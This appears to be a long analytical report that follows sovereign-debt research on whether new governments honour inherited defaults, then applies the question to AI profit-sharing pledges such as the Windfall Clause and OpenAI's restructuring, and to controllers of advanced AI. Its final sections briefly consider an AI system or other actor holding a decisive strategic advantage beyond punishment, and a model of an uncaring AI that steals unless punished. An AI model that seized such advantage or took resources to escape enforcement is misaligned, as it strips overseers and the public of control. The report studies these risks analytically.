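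Tomz found little evidence that creditors enforced payment by threatening force, imposing trade sanctions or agreeing among themselves to stop lending to defaulters. However, Graf von Luckner and Horn (2025), in *Beyond Market Exclusion*, describe a rule that worked much like such an agreement. In 1827, after Spain tried to list a new bond while in default, the London Stock Exchange's committee announced that it would not recognize dealings in new bonds from any government that had not paid the interest on earlier loans. This may help explain why Ferdinand VII could borrow in Paris but hardly at all in London. The rule also meant that a settlement could reopen the London market to a government even if investors trusted it no more than before.

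### The defaulters of the 1930s

Most Latin American governments defaulted during the Great Depression, but Argentina's national government kept paying. In 1989 the economists Erika Jorgensen and Jeffrey Sachs compared Argentina with four defaulters (Bolivia, Chile, Colombia and Peru) and found that its repayment record did not give it better access to private lenders after the Second World War.

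Peter Lindert and Peter Morton reached a similar conclusion the same year after tracing the foreign bonds of ten large borrowers from 1850 to 1983. They wrote that "investors seem to pay little attention to the past repayment record" of governments (quoted in Cruces and Trebesch 2011, *Sovereign Defaults*). Cruces and Trebesch add that the early studies of this kind found that a past default raised later interest rates by at most half a percentage point.

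These results are weaker evidence against the credit motive than they appear. For some time after the Second World War, hardly any government could sell bonds abroad, whatever its record, because countries restricted the movement of capital. Argentina had earned a good reputation, but the market for its bonds had largely shut down. Large-scale private lending resumed only in the 1970s, about forty years after the defaults.

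Most of the defaulters had also settled by then, so the later comparisons were mainly between governments that had always paid and governments that had defaulted and then settled. If settling restores credit, lenders should treat the two groups alike, and Lindert and Morton found that they did. Their work provides much less evidence about what happens to a government that never settles.

The episode still gives a successor little reason to pay old debts in full. A new ruler who took over in 1935 and did so would have spent a great deal for access to loans that nobody was offering. He could have waited, settled in the 1940s for less, and probably borrowed on much the same terms thirty years later.

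### Larger losses and slower returns

Cruces and Trebesch suspected that earlier researchers had found small effects because they recorded only whether a country had defaulted, which treats a short delay in payment the same as a loss of nine-tenths of the claim. Using almost 200 sources, Cruces and Trebesch estimated creditors' losses in all 180 debt restructurings with foreign banks and bondholders between 1970 and 2010, which involved 68 countries.

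They compared the value of the old and new debt at the same interest rate. Suppose a government owes $1,000 due in one year and persuades creditors to wait six years, without further interest. If investors want a return of 10 percent, the old debt is worth $909 and the new debt $564, so the haircut is 38 percent even though the face value hasn't changed. The average haircut across all the deals was 37 percent. About two-thirds of the deals only postponed payment, and these cost creditors 24 percent on average. Deals that also reduced the face value cost them 65 percent.

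Cruces and Trebesch then looked at monthly spreads on 47 countries' bonds from 1993 to 2010. When they considered only whether a country had restructured, spreads were 2.6 percentage points higher in the first year after the deal and 1.5 points higher in the second, with no clear effect later. This matched earlier research. When they accounted for the size of the haircut, the effect lasted longer. After a 40 percent haircut, spreads were 2.7 points higher in the first year and still 1.3 points higher in the fourth and fifth.

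Cruces and Trebesch also measured how long governments waited to borrow again after 67 deals that had ended a default for good. The average was 2.3 years after haircuts below 30 percent and 6.1 years after larger ones. More than half of the governments that imposed haircuts above 60 percent had still not borrowed again after ten years. After allowing for income, credit ratings and other differences between countries, they found that a haircut 30 percentage points larger roughly halved a government's chance of borrowing again in any given year. They kept these conclusions in the version published in 2013.

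The higher interest alone would not deter many successors. Suppose one inherits $10 billion of debt, can impose a haircut of either 30 or 60 percent, and then sells $1 billion of ten-year bonds in each of the next five years. The larger haircut saves it $3 billion. On the simpler of the two sets of estimates, that haircut also adds about two percentage points to the interest rate on the first year's bonds and just under one point to the rate on the fifth year's. The extra interest comes to about $650 million over the life of the bonds. The successor would have to sell about $23 billion of bonds in those five years for the extra interest to equal the saving, so it has more to fear from losing access to credit for a decade than from paying a higher rate.

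All this assumes that the haircut causes the worse terms. Cruces and Trebesch don't claim to have proved this, and they say they can't tell whether they are seeing punishment, damage to reputation or neither. Countries in ruins tend to impose large haircuts, and lenders would avoid such countries anyway. Iraq imposed a haircut of 89 percent by this measure and then waited a long time to sell bonds on its own credit, but years of war could explain the delay on their own.

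### Borrowing while in default

Graf von Luckner and Horn tested whether governments in default can borrow, using confidential records that governments file with the World Bank. Until recently, most researchers assumed that such governments could not, and measured how long a government was shut out of credit only from the date it settled. The records cover 54,881 loans and bonds from foreign private creditors to public borrowers in 120 poor and middle-income countries between 1970 and 2020. They identify 1,886 separate lenders and show how much each was owed.

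Earlier researchers usually counted a country as borrowing again only if its total debt to private creditors rose. They did this to exclude loans that banks made only so that a debtor could pay the interest it already owed them. But if a government repays $500 million to old lenders and borrows $200 million from a new one, its total debt falls by $300 million, and the older method counts it as having no access to credit. Ecuador's total debt to private creditors fell for six years in a row around its 1999 default, yet foreign banks kept making new loans to it, including syndicated loans led by Deutsche Bank and BBVA in 2003 and 2004.

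The results depend heavily on what counts as borrowing again:

| What counts as borrowing again | Median wait after default | Share of defaulters within a year |
|---|---|---|
| The debt to any one lender rises | 9 months | 61 percent |
| The debt to any one lender doubles | 12 months | 52 percent |
| A lender with no existing claims makes a loan | 14 months | 45 percent |
| Total debt to private lenders rises | 36 months | 18 percent |

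Elsewhere in the study, the older method gives a median of 26 months, still almost three times the median from the new method. Loans from lenders with no existing claims are the most informative, because these lenders have no old debt to protect. More than three-quarters of defaulters borrowed from some lender before reaching a final settlement.

This seriously weakens the threat in Eaton and Gersovitz's theory. When Graf von Luckner and Horn put such short exclusions into a standard model of sovereign debt, the model's government could sustain hardly any debt and defaulted most of the time. Real governments borrow a good deal and usually pay, so they must fear something besides a short exclusion from borrowing.

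Graf von Luckner and Horn think governments fear losing lenders if they default. The number of creditors fell by about half within five years of a default. New loans came increasingly from lenders that specialized in lending to risky governments, and bond investors stayed away longest. Ten years after defaulting, more than half of governments had not sold a new international bond. Brazil defaulted in 1982 and took until the early 2000s to attract lenders as cautious as those it had before.

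The study measured the fall in new credit by comparing what each lender provided to a defaulter with what it provided to its other clients in the same year. New credit fell by 53 percent on average. This comparison rules out the explanation that the lender was cutting its lending everywhere, but the country's own economic crisis could still have caused both the default and the fall in lending.

How long the loss lasts is less certain than how large it is. Measured by country, new credit was still about 75 percent below its earlier level after a decade. But within existing relationships between a lender and a government, Graf von Luckner and Horn found that lending began to recover after four years, and the shortfall soon became too small to distinguish from chance. They suggest that old lenders eventually return while new ones stay away. They acknowledge that some of the lasting fall may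 reflect broader changes in world lending.

Interest rates rose little after default, by 0.3 to 0.4 percentage points on variable-rate loans three to five years later. Governments may have borrowed less instead of paying much more, and lenders may have demanded fees or collateral that the records do not show. A successor that looked only at the interest rates other defaulters paid would underestimate how much credit it could lose.

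Some governments that defaulted amid war or political collapse were exceptions and found no private lender for years. Albania was one of them. It defaulted in 1991, as communist rule was ending, and its creditors eventually lost about 80 percent. A new ruler who takes over after an upheaval may therefore wait much longer than the median of nine months.

Graf von Luckner and Horn measured the cost of defaulting, not the benefit of settling. A successor that inherits a default has already lost many of its country's lenders and needs to know how many would return if it paid. Their results suggest it could get some bank loans without settling but would struggle to sell bonds. They did not compare governments that settled with similar ones that refused.

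### When a reputation is lost

Fourakis (2025), in *Sovereign Default and Government Reputation*, argues that a defaulter loses most of its lenders' trust before it misses a payment, so making up the payment might restore only part of it. He studied 78 countries from 2010 to 2019, using the prices of credit default swaps, contracts that insure investors against default, to estimate how likely investors thought a default was in each future year.

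When a government's deficit was larger than the International Monetary Fund had forecast by 1 percent of national output, the implied odds of a later default rose by about 2 percent. This held even after accounting for the deficit's effect on future debt, so investors seem to have learned something about the government itself. But even for the riskiest countries, a deficit surprise of this size added only about 0.2 percentage points to the chance of default.

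Fourakis then built a model in which lenders try to tell responsible governments from irresponsible ones, and fitted it to Argentina's borrowing and the pattern of spreads that Cruces and Trebesch had found. An irresponsible government at first imitates a responsible one by borrowing moderately. As its debt grows, the imitation is no longer worthwhile, and it borrows heavily until it defaults. The default barely changes lenders' estimate of the chance that the government is responsible, which is 2.28 percent just before and 2.31 percent just after.

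The model could also explain a puzzling result in Cruces and Trebesch. In their strictest estimates, the size of the haircut has no clear effect on spreads for three years and then a strong one. In the model, an irresponsible government borrows quickly soon after a settlement, so lenders can identify it without knowing the haircut. Later, responsible governments catch up in debt and the two become harder to tell apart. The old haircut then helps lenders distinguish them, because a government that finds default less painful would have held out for a larger one.

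If Fourakis is right, paying the old creditors would only partly repair an inherited reputation. Lenders would also want to see the new government control its deficits, which it could start doing without a settlement. But this conclusion comes from a model. Although the data on swap prices show that investors learn from budgets, they cannot show that investors learn almost nothing from a default, because Fourakis excluded countries in default.

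Fourakis assumes, for simplicity, that a newly elected government is always as responsible or irresponsible as the one it replaces, so his model cannot show whether a successor deserves the old government's reputation. He notes that one could easily change this assumption.

### Whose reputation is it?

The political scientists Fiona McGillivray and Alastair Smith make nearly the opposite assumption. In *Punishing the Prince* (2008), they imagine two countries that gain by cooperating year after year, although each could gain more in any one year by cheating. If a leader cheats, the other country refuses to cooperate until someone else takes over, so the new leader starts with a clean record.

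This gives citizens a reason to remove a leader who cheats. Suppose renewed cooperation would benefit them by 20 units. If removing the leader would harm them by 5, as it might in a democracy, they will do it, and a leader who expects this will avoid cheating. If removal would take a bloody uprising that harms them by 50, they will put up with the leader and the punishment. McGillivray and Smith therefore expect a change of leader to matter more in autocracies, where bad relations can last until the ruler loses power. Leaders cheat less often in democracies, so a new one usually has no bad relations to repair.

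They tested this in 2004 with data on trade between pairs of countries and found that a change of leader affected trade far more in autocracies than in democracies. The result fits the theory, but the fall of a dictator often brings violence, new officials and new economic policies, any of which could change trade even if foreigners held no grudge.

Applied to debt, the theory implies that a successor has less reason to settle an old default, because lenders who blamed the previous ruler would lend to the new one without a settlement. But lenders could still blame a successor that stopped paying debts its predecessor had been paying on time.

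A new government is also less likely to get a clean start with debt than with trade. Governments usually gain from ending a trade boycott when a dictator falls, but a bondholder who forgives the new ruler still owns the bond and wants to be paid. Even if every investor trusted the successor, unpaid creditors could try to block its new bonds, as French holders of Tsarist bonds did in 1996.

Nineteenth-century lenders often seem to have held the state responsible for its debts, rather than a particular government. Latin American republics replaced their presidents many times during defaults that lasted for decades, and each new government still had to settle the old debts before it could borrow in London. But the Stock Exchange's rule could explain this, since it applied to a country's unpaid bonds regardless of who was in power.

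The Southern Confederacy is another imperfect test. *Gunboats, Reputation, and Sovereign Repayment* (2004) notes that many of the states that formed it in 1861 had defaulted in the 1840s, and that its president, Jefferson Davis, had argued in Congress for repudiating state debts. Despite these bad records, the new government sold some cotton bonds in England, worth less than 2 percent of its spending. It issued them largely to pay overdue bills to gun makers who had stopped giving it credit, and it was still paying on them in March 1865, weeks before its capital fell. Lenders did not entirely refuse it, but it was at war and depended on foreign guns, so it had reasons to pay that had little to do with its reputation.

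Renshon, Dafoe and Huth (2018), in *Leader Influence and Reputation Formation in World Politics*, used two survey experiments to measure how far a reputation follows the leader and how far it stays with the country. One survey described an abstract dispute between countries, and the other described a detailed conflict between the United States and Iran. Respondents read about a country's conduct in earlier crises and judged how it would behave in a new one. To separate the leader's record from the country's, the researchers gave different respondents different information about who had been in charge.

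They found large reputation effects for countries and moderate ones for leaders. A leader's record counted for more when respondents read that the leader had more influence over decisions. By this logic, a government that replaced a personal dictator would get more of a fresh start than one that replaced a regime run by committee, but it would rarely escape the country's history altogether.

The experiments randomly assigned the information, so differences between respondents cannot explain the results. But they concerned a country's resolve in a military dispute, and respondents had no money at stake. A bond investor has more reason to study a new government closely, and may care about things that outlast any ruler, such as the tax system.

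Lenders seem to consider who or what was to blame. In a 2012 study, Dias, Richmond and Wang found that half of the countries that suffered a natural disaster regained normal access to credit within three years, while half of all defaulters still had not after seven. Lenders may be less willing to accept a dictator's misrule as an excuse from the government that follows. An earthquake is easy to verify and gives no information about future policy, but a new ruler may turn out to be as bad as the last.

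### Who chooses to settle

Even if governments that settle old debts borrow sooner than those that refuse, the settlement may not be the reason. Suppose 100 new governments inherit a default, and half of them are strong. Whether or not they settle, strong governments have an 80 percent chance of getting loans within five years, and weak ones have a 20 percent chance. If 40 of the strong governments and 10 of the weak ones settle, about 34 of the 50 that settle will get loans, compared with about 16 of the 50 that refuse. Those that settle get loans about twice as often because more of them are strong, even though settling has no effect in this example.

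The bias can also run the other way. Spain settled with its old creditors in 1834 because it badly needed money for a civil war, and stopped paying again within two years. If many governments settle in desperation, a simple comparison will make settlement look less useful than it is.

Researchers can reduce the problem by comparing similar borrowers, and the choice of comparison can reverse a result. When Graf von Luckner and Horn made no adjustments, they found that governments borrowed more after a default than before. Heavy borrowers are more likely to default, so in raw data their defaults can look like the cause of their borrowing. Once the researchers adjusted for lasting differences between countries and yearly changes in worldwide lending, they found that credit fell after a default. The fall stayed between 53 and 62 percent in their stricter comparisons.

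The way researchers choose which settlements to study creates another bias. Cruces and Trebesch analyzed later borrowing only for settlements that fully cured the default and lasted at least four years without another restructuring. They left out Peru's 1983 deal because Peru soon fell behind again, and Russia's 1997 deal on Soviet debts because Russia restructured the same debts three years later. These exclusions made sense for studying what happens after a crisis ends, but a successor deciding whether to settle cannot know in advance that the deal will last. The average wait after successful deals may therefore make its prospects of borrowing again look too good.

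Settlements also usually coincide with other changes. Of the 67 deals, 17 were part of the Brady plan, which came with economic reforms and backing from the International Monetary Fund. Iraq's debt relief also depended on Fund programs. If lenders return after such a deal, they may be responding to lower debt, better policies or the expectation of another rescue. West Germany's yields fell during its debt talks, but its economy was also booming.

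Hardly any of these samples isolate a change of regime. Cruces and Trebesch included a marker for a government's first two years in office, and their results held. But the marker is the same whether a government won a routine election or captured the capital in a rebellion. It also adjusts only for the average effect of a new government on spreads, and doesn't test whether lenders penalize a new government less for an old haircut than they would the government that imposed it.

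A better study would compare rulers who inherited a default with rulers who stayed in power after causing one, and ask whether settling the debt helped both groups equally. The timing of the change in ruler would also need to be mostly unrelated to the economy, as when a leader dies suddenly in office. Such cases are uncommon, and many would bring a close ally of the old ruler to power, so researchers could learn little from them about a successor who had fought to overthrow the government that borrowed the money.

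## What happens to an AI company's sharing pledge when control changes

An AI company's new owner may find a pledge to share future profits easier to escape than a debt. The pledge is much less definite than a bondholder's claim to a fixed sum, and it is often owed to people who have never dealt with the company.

### The Windfall Clause

*The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020) proposes a detailed sharing pledge. A company that adopts the clause promises to give away part of its profits if they ever become enormous, and makes this promise before it has any serious prospect of earning them. The amount depends on the company's yearly pre-tax profit relative to world output. In an illustrative version, the company gives away nothing from profit up to 0.1 percent of world output, 1 percent of profit between 0.1 and 1 percent, 20 percent of profit between 1 and 10 percent,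 and half of anything above that.

For example, if a company earned $5 trillion in 2060, when world output was $268 trillion, it would owe about a tenth of its profit:

| Part of the profit | Rate | Payment |
|---|---|---|
| First $268 billion | 0 percent | $0 |
| Next $2,412 billion | 1 percent | $24 billion |
| Remaining $2,320 billion | 20 percent | $464 billion |
| $5,000 billion in total | | $488 billion |

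O'Keefe and colleagues found no company in history that had earned enough to reach the 20 percent bracket. Apple's profit in 2018 was about 0.06 percent of world output.

A company can make this promise cheaply because it will probably never have to pay. O'Keefe and colleagues imagine a company in 2019 with a 1 percent chance of owing $488 billion a year forever, starting in 2060. Discounted at 10 percent a year, the promise costs the company about $650 million in 2019. By the same method, it would cost about $4.9 trillion once the profits arrived. By then the company would have had decades of goodwill from employees, customers and governments. A buyer that took over in 2059 would take on the obligation but get little of the goodwill, much as a new government inherits debts when its predecessor has already spent the money.

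O'Keefe and colleagues argue that the promise would be legally binding. The company would sign a contract with a distributor, an organization that receives the money and passes it on, and American courts often enforce promises to charities even when the charity gives nothing in return. Shareholders who objected would probably have only three years from the signing to sue in Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated. The contract could also require the company to pay the distributor's legal fees and share any AI that would help it win in court. But O'Keefe and colleagues concede that a company this rich might find loopholes or bribe and threaten judges, and a controller beyond the reach of courts would need some other reason to pay.

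### What a new owner takes on

Whether the pledge survives a takeover depends on how the takeover happens. If someone buys the company's shares, the company still exists and still owes what it promised, just as a state still owes its debts after a change of government. If two companies merge, the surviving one normally takes on the debts of both.

A company that buys another's assets, such as its models, patents and data centers, normally doesn't take on the seller's debts. American courts make exceptions if the buyer agreed to take on the debts, if the deal is effectively a merger, if the buyer is really the old company under a new name, or if the seller meant to cheat its creditors. A company may not need to buy the assets at all. In 2024 Microsoft hired most of the staff of Inflection, an AI startup, and paid to license its models without buying the company.

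O'Keefe and colleagues consider the risk that a company would sell its AI to a buyer that had not signed the clause. They answer that the sale price would count as profit, so the company would owe a share of the price under the clause instead. Shareholders would gain by selling only if the buyer paid more than the technology was worth to the company.

This answer works if the technology is already making enormous profits, but not if the company sells early. Suppose a company's technology has a 1 percent chance of being worth $10 trillion and is otherwise worthless. A buyer who isn't bound by the pledge and doesn't mind risk would pay $100 billion for it. If world output is $120 trillion, the clause exempts the first $120 billion of a year's profit, so the seller could owe nothing on the sale. If the clause would have taken a tenth of the $10 trillion, the technology is worth only $90 billion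 to the company that signed the pledge. Selling therefore gives its shareholders an extra $10 billion, at the expense of the people the pledge was meant to help.

The contract could forbid any sale unless the buyer also signs. But the seller might break that promise, and the distributor would have to sue for compensation.

A government could take the technology without buying it. The US Constitution requires the government to pay for property it takes, but the payment goes to the property's owner, and people with contracts that depend on the property may get nothing. In 1917 the US government requisitioned a steel company's entire output of steel plate for the following year. A customer with a contract to buy some of that steel below the market price asked the government for compensation. The Supreme Court rejected the claim in 1923, reasoning that the government had taken the steel and not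 the contract. If a government took a company's models in the same way, the distributor might be left with a claim on a company that no longer had any profits to share.

A government might also tax the profits heavily, which a private contract cannot prevent. O'Keefe and colleagues hope that a pledge to share profits worldwide would discourage seizure, because other countries would resent losing their share. This diplomatic reason to keep the pledge would be stronger the more the government needed those countries.

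### What a court could award

A distributor could prove that the company had broken its promise and still recover very little. If the company sold its technology before the enormous profits arrived, a court would have to put a value on profits that might never exist. If the profits had already arrived, the court could calculate the debt from the company's accounts.

In the example, the distributor lost a 1 percent chance of $1 trillion, so fair compensation would be $10 billion. A judge who put the chance at 0.1 percent would award $1 billion. English courts can compensate people for losing a chance, but they award nothing if they consider the chance purely speculative. A claim that a startup might soon earn a large part of the world's income could easily sound speculative. The distributor would also need the company's internal records to prove how promising the technology was.

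If the company thought it had a 30 percent chance of losing in court and having to pay the full $10 billion, breaking the promise would cost it $3 billion on average, before legal fees, compared with $10 billion for keeping it.

A court can sometimes order a company to do what it promised, but English and American courts usually do this only when money would be inadequate compensation. They may consider money adequate if the promise was to pay money. They are also reluctant to undo a sale to a buyer who paid in good faith without knowing of the pledge. A carefully written contract could reduce these problems, for example by having a panel of experts calculate the loss. But the company would want some skeptics on the panel, and a court might strike down terms that looked like a penalty.

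### OpenAI's profit caps

OpenAI has already changed a pledge of this kind. It began in 2015 as a nonprofit that promised to develop AI for the benefit of humanity. In 2019 it created a for-profit business that the nonprofit controlled, and it capped investors' returns. The first investors could receive at most one hundred times what they put in. Anything above the caps would go to the nonprofit.

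In late 2024, OpenAI announced a plan to change this structure. Weiss writes in *Aligned Structuring of AI Startups* that the plan would have taken control of the business away from the nonprofit and, reportedly, removed the caps. In April 2025, AI researchers, lawyers and three Nobel laureates asked the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who oversee charities in those states, to block it. The next month OpenAI said the nonprofit would keep control.

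OpenAI completed the restructuring in October 2025. Its business became a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must weigh a public purpose against shareholders' financial interests. Investors exchanged their capped claims for ordinary shares, which have no limit on returns. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about a quarter of the company and a right to more shares if the share price rises more than tenfold after 15 years.

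The attorneys general did not oppose this version, but they set conditions. The nonprofit had to keep the power to appoint and remove the company's directors. On questions of safety and security, the directors may consider only the company's mission, not its shareholders' returns, and a committee of the nonprofit can stop the release of a model. These conditions preserved much of the nonprofit's formal control but did not require the company to keep the caps.

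The exchange could make the nonprofit richer or poorer, depending on how well OpenAI does. As an illustration, suppose the caps would have let investors and employees keep the first $5 trillion the company ever paid out, with everything above that going to the nonprofit:

| Total paid out | Nonprofit's part under the caps | Nonprofit's part with a quarter of the shares |
|---|---|---|
| $2 trillion | $0 | $0.5 trillion |
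| $6.7 trillion | $1.7 trillion | $1.7 trillion |
| $20 trillion | $15 trillion | $5 trillion |

In this example, the nonprofit does better with shares if OpenAI is merely very successful, but much worse if OpenAI earns the kind of windfall where the caps mattered most. The right to extra shares would make up some of the difference.

The caps may have limited investors' gains less than they appeared to. Weiss points out that large technology companies often invest in AI startups for reasons other than financial returns, such as early access to new technology, and that investors can profit in ways a cap doesn't cover. For example, a cloud company that invests in a startup can also make money by selling it computing power, which leaves the startup with less profit to share.

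OpenAI's restructuring is limited evidence of how a successor would treat a sharing pledge, because the organization that made the promise also changed it, under much the same leadership. The restructuring resembles a government renegotiating its own debts more than a new government dealing with its predecessor's.

### The lawsuit over the founding promises

Elon Musk, who helped found OpenAI, sued over its move toward profit. According to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026), he had put $38 million into OpenAI in its first years. He accused its leaders of breaching a charitable trust and unjustly enriching themselves. On May 18, 2026, a jury in Oakland, California, found after about two hours that he had sued too late. The verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted it.

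The jury never decided whether OpenAI had broken its promises (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI had argued for a three-year time limit on the charitable trust claim and a two-year limit on the unjust enrichment claim (Free Press Journal, 2026). Musk's lawyer told the Daily Journal (2026) that he thought the evidence of a breach was strong and that he planned to appeal.

Accounts differ on what remains of the case. Mondaq's *AI世纪诉讼未完待续*, written after August 10, 2026, reports that antitrust claims were continuing and that the judge had appointed a mediator for the whole dispute. Musk had asked for a separate final judgment so that he could appeal at once, but the judge had not ruled on the request and Musk had not yet appealed. Infobae's *Un juez fijó para marzo el juicio de las empresas de Musk* (2026), published in late November, says that the judge closed the case. Musk's companies are due to face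 OpenAI in a separate antitrust trial in Texas on March 15, 2027, but that suit does not concern the founding promises.

Time limits on lawsuits could be a serious problem for a pledge that might not pay out for decades. A company could weaken the pledge long before anyone knew whether there would be profits to share, and by the time the loss was obvious, it could be too late to sue. A short limit would protect the Windfall Clause from shareholders who objected to it, but a similar limit could also protect a company that abandoned its pledge.

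### Who speaks for the beneficiaries

West Germany's private creditors helped negotiate the London settlement and could refuse its terms, but the people meant to benefit from OpenAI's pledge had no such choice. OpenAI set up a panel of advisers that consulted community groups about the nonprofit's future work, but the nonprofit's board and the two attorneys general decided the outcome. The foundation received the shares, so other people will benefit only through what it does with them. It has announced an initial plan to spend $25 billion on health and on protecting society from the risks of AI.

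This arrangement is normal for charities, because a promise to benefit humanity isn't owed to any identified person. O'Keefe and colleagues note that usually only a state attorney general can sue a charity's managers for misusing its money, and attorneys general have little incentive to. They suggest giving an outside party a contractual right to monitor and sue the managers. The French holders of Tsarist bonds, by contrast, knew what they owned and could organize to press their claims.

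A sharing pledge usually has no market price, because nobody trades claims under it. The prices of state debt in 1790 showed within months that investors expected to be paid under Hamilton's plan. If a new owner quietly intends to abandon a sharing pledge, the public won't see a fall in price beforehand.

Breaking a sharing pledge may also harm later fundraising less than repudiating a bond would, because an AI company's investors get more if it gives away less. Lenders in Eaton and Gersovitz's model punish a borrower for breaking its promise. But in 2025 the Japanese investment company SoftBank reserved the right to reduce a planned investment in OpenAI if, by the end of the year, OpenAI had not changed the structure that contained its pledge.

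O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that companies give the distributor shares, or bonds that turn into shares if profits become enormous. The distributor would then be an identified owner, so a buyer would have to pay for the distributor's shares in a takeover, and a US government that seized them would owe compensation. If the company sold its technology early, the distributor would own part of the proceeds. The OpenAI Foundation now has some of this protection, since its shares are easier to value and defend in court than its old claim to whatever investors could not keep.

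## What would make a new controller of advanced AI keep inherited promises

Shares protect a charity only while the company's controller obeys the courts. That controller might be a company that has bought the technology and still answers to the law, or a government that has taken it but has strong rivals abroad. It might also be a person, group or AI system with a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that its holder could overpower every rival and need not fear punishment.

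Nobody knows whether a decisive advantage is possible. As Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, point out, a state that wanted one would first have to reduce the harm its enemies could do by retaliating to a level it could accept, which would be very hard. If a controller did get that far, most of the reasons that successors have had for paying would disappear:

| Reason to pay | Company under law | Government with rivals | Holder of a decisive advantage |
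|---|---|---|---|
| New loans, or whatever takes their place | Needs investment, chips, energy and skilled people | Needs foreign money, chips and energy | Can take what it needs |
| Rewards from other governments | Permission to operate and sell | Recognition, trade and peace | Does not need them |
| Supporters hold the claims | Matters if staff or investors own them | Matters if voters own them, less if foreigners do | Matters only if it still needs supporters |
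| Continuity with the predecessor | Courts may impose it | Helps it claim old treaties and territory | Has little practical value |
| Moral conviction | Possible | Possible | Possible, and needs nobody else |

### A company that still answers to the law

The investors, suppliers and employees an AI company depends on could refuse to deal with a new owner that broke an inherited pledge, much as lenders refuse a defaulter, but most have little reason to. Investors receive more if the company gives away less. A chipmaker or power company mainly cares whether the new owner pays its own bills, and lenders seem to have judged the Soviet Union similarly. Employees are the most likely exception, because some may have joined because of the pledge and they can leave for a rival. But their threat to leave will weaken if AI systems take over more of their work.

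The law is therefore the company's main reason to keep the pledge. In *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, Thompson (2025) models when the threat of punishment works. He imagines a very capable AI that cares nothing for people and wants zinc, which people own. The AI is better off stealing the zinc than buying it unless people punish theft. People lose something by punishing the AI, so they will do it only if they would lose more by tolerating the theft. The AI has a reason to buy only in that case.

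The same reasoning applies to a company that owes money under a pledge. Suppose it withholds $100 billion. If making it pay would cost the public $20 billion in legal fees and disruption, the government can credibly threaten to enforce the pledge. But if hospitals and power grids came to depend on the company's AI, and it could interrupt their service during a dispute, enforcement might cost $200 billion, and the government would probably give in even though the law hadn't changed.

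Courts might also decline to recognize some promises to share future wealth. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) considers deals that people might make before anyone knows who will gain from advanced AI. It notes that under most common-law systems, people generally cannot sign away income from a contract that does not exist yet. They could put money in escrow, where a third party holds it until the terms are met, but this works only for wealth that already exists. A company's contract to pay a charity, such as the Windfall Clause, is more likely to be enforceable than a bet between two people about fortunes that neither has.

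People may also misjudge what such claims are worth. In the 1990s the Russian government gave every citizen a voucher for a share of the nation's wealth, and most people sold theirs almost immediately for very little. Forethought therefore suggests that courts, perhaps with help from AI, could cancel deals that were clearly unwise when people made them.

A rule of this kind would protect people who sold too cheaply, but a new owner could also use it by arguing that its predecessor had foolishly promised too much. Someone would have to distinguish a real mistake from later regret, much as Sack's proposed tribunal would have had to judge which debts were odious.

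### A government that still has rivals

Forethought's main example is a deal between the United States and China. Suppose each has an even chance of gaining a decisive advantage, and the winner would control 10,000 units of resources while the loser would have 1. They could instead agree in advance to take 5,000 each.

The value of the deal depends on how much each side cares about getting more when it already has a lot. Forethought assumes logarithmic utility, under which every tenfold increase is worth the same. Going from 1 unit to 100 is then worth as much as going from 100 to 10,000. An even chance of 1 or 10,000 is therefore worth the same as a sure 100, and the deal offers each side 5,000, fifty times as much.

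As one side pulls ahead, it demands more and there is less to gain from a deal:

| Chance that the US wins | Least the US would accept | Least China would accept | Left over to share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 percent | 100 | 100 | 9,800 |
| 90 percent | 3,981 | 2.5 | 6,016 |
| 99 percent | 9,120 | 1.1 | 879 |

Both sides would accept an even split as long as neither has more than about a 92 percent chance of winning. Forethought also shows that waiting reduces the gain from a deal on average. If the odds are even today and will shift to 90–10 in favor of one side or the other, the gain will fall from 9,800 to 6,016.

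Given these figures, both governments have reason to make the promise, but the winner has to keep it after the uncertainty has gone. By then it could have all 10,000 units, so keeping the promise means giving up 5,000. States usually keep agreements partly because they fear sanctions and a bad reputation, and Forethought accepts that neither threat would restrain a state that could win outright by cheating. Lenders face the same problem in Eaton and Gersovitz's model, where a government stops paying once it no longer needs credit.

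On Forethought's assumptions, though, even weak enforcement could be enough. A state with logarithmic utility that already has 5,000 units would gain very little from another 5,000. It would do better to split evenly if cheating carried more than about a 7.5 percent chance of failing and leaving it with 1 unit. A ruler who valued every unit equally would cheat unless the chance of failure was above about 50 percent. The prospects for such a deal therefore depend heavily on whether the winner is content with a large share or wants everything.

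Forethought offers several ways to preserve that risk. The two countries could grow in proportion, so that neither gets far enough ahead to win outright. They could also answer small violations with small punishments. This would work if each could see what the other was doing, if no single violation could be decisive, and if both cared enough about the future. Arms control treaties relied on similar conditions. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty limited defenses against nuclear weapons because a country that can still be hurt has less reason to attack. But an arrangement between the two countries could still fail if one developed a decisive technology in secret.

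The two countries could also make shorter agreements and renegotiate them. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 allowed for a review after thirty years, partly because its signatories did not know how valuable the continent's resources would be. But whoever is stronger when the agreement expires will demand better terms, so both sides might race to be stronger.

A more radical idea is to have AI systems enforce the agreement. Each country could give its systems the power to retaliate if the other cheated, even when retaliating would no longer benefit the country. It could also let them damage its own assets if it broke its word. This is attractive for inherited promises because the systems would bind a new president as firmly as the one who signed. But each country would still have to verify what the other's systems would do, and a new president might find a way to reprogram their own country's systems.

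Lastly, the two countries could jointly build an enforcer, such as a military force run by AI systems and strong enough to deter either of them. In the past, anyone who captured such a force would have gained control of everything, but Forethought hopes that two countries could design AI systems that nobody could tamper with. Guive Assadi is more doubtful in *The case for AI property rights*, because one party could hide a back door in the design that the less sophisticated party might not find. The United Nations did collect Iraq's compensation for Kuwait, but Iraq was much weaker than the governments behind the arrangement. Forethought is unsure whether any of these methods would work, though more hopeful than not.

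### Promises that outlast the people who made them

Patell and Guest examine a more modest promise. They ask how the United States could convince its rivals that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. Rivals that did not believe this might attack first, so convincing them would lower the risk of war. A government that already has plenty of money could well keep its promises to preserve peace, as other governments do so that they can borrow again.

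They describe two obstacles. First, a promise made when countries are roughly equal may mean little after one becomes far more powerful. Second, a country's intentions can change because new people take office or the same people change their minds, which they call type shift. In Cole and colleagues' model, a successor can reveal its type by settling an old debt, but here the reassurance has to come before anyone knows who the successor will be.

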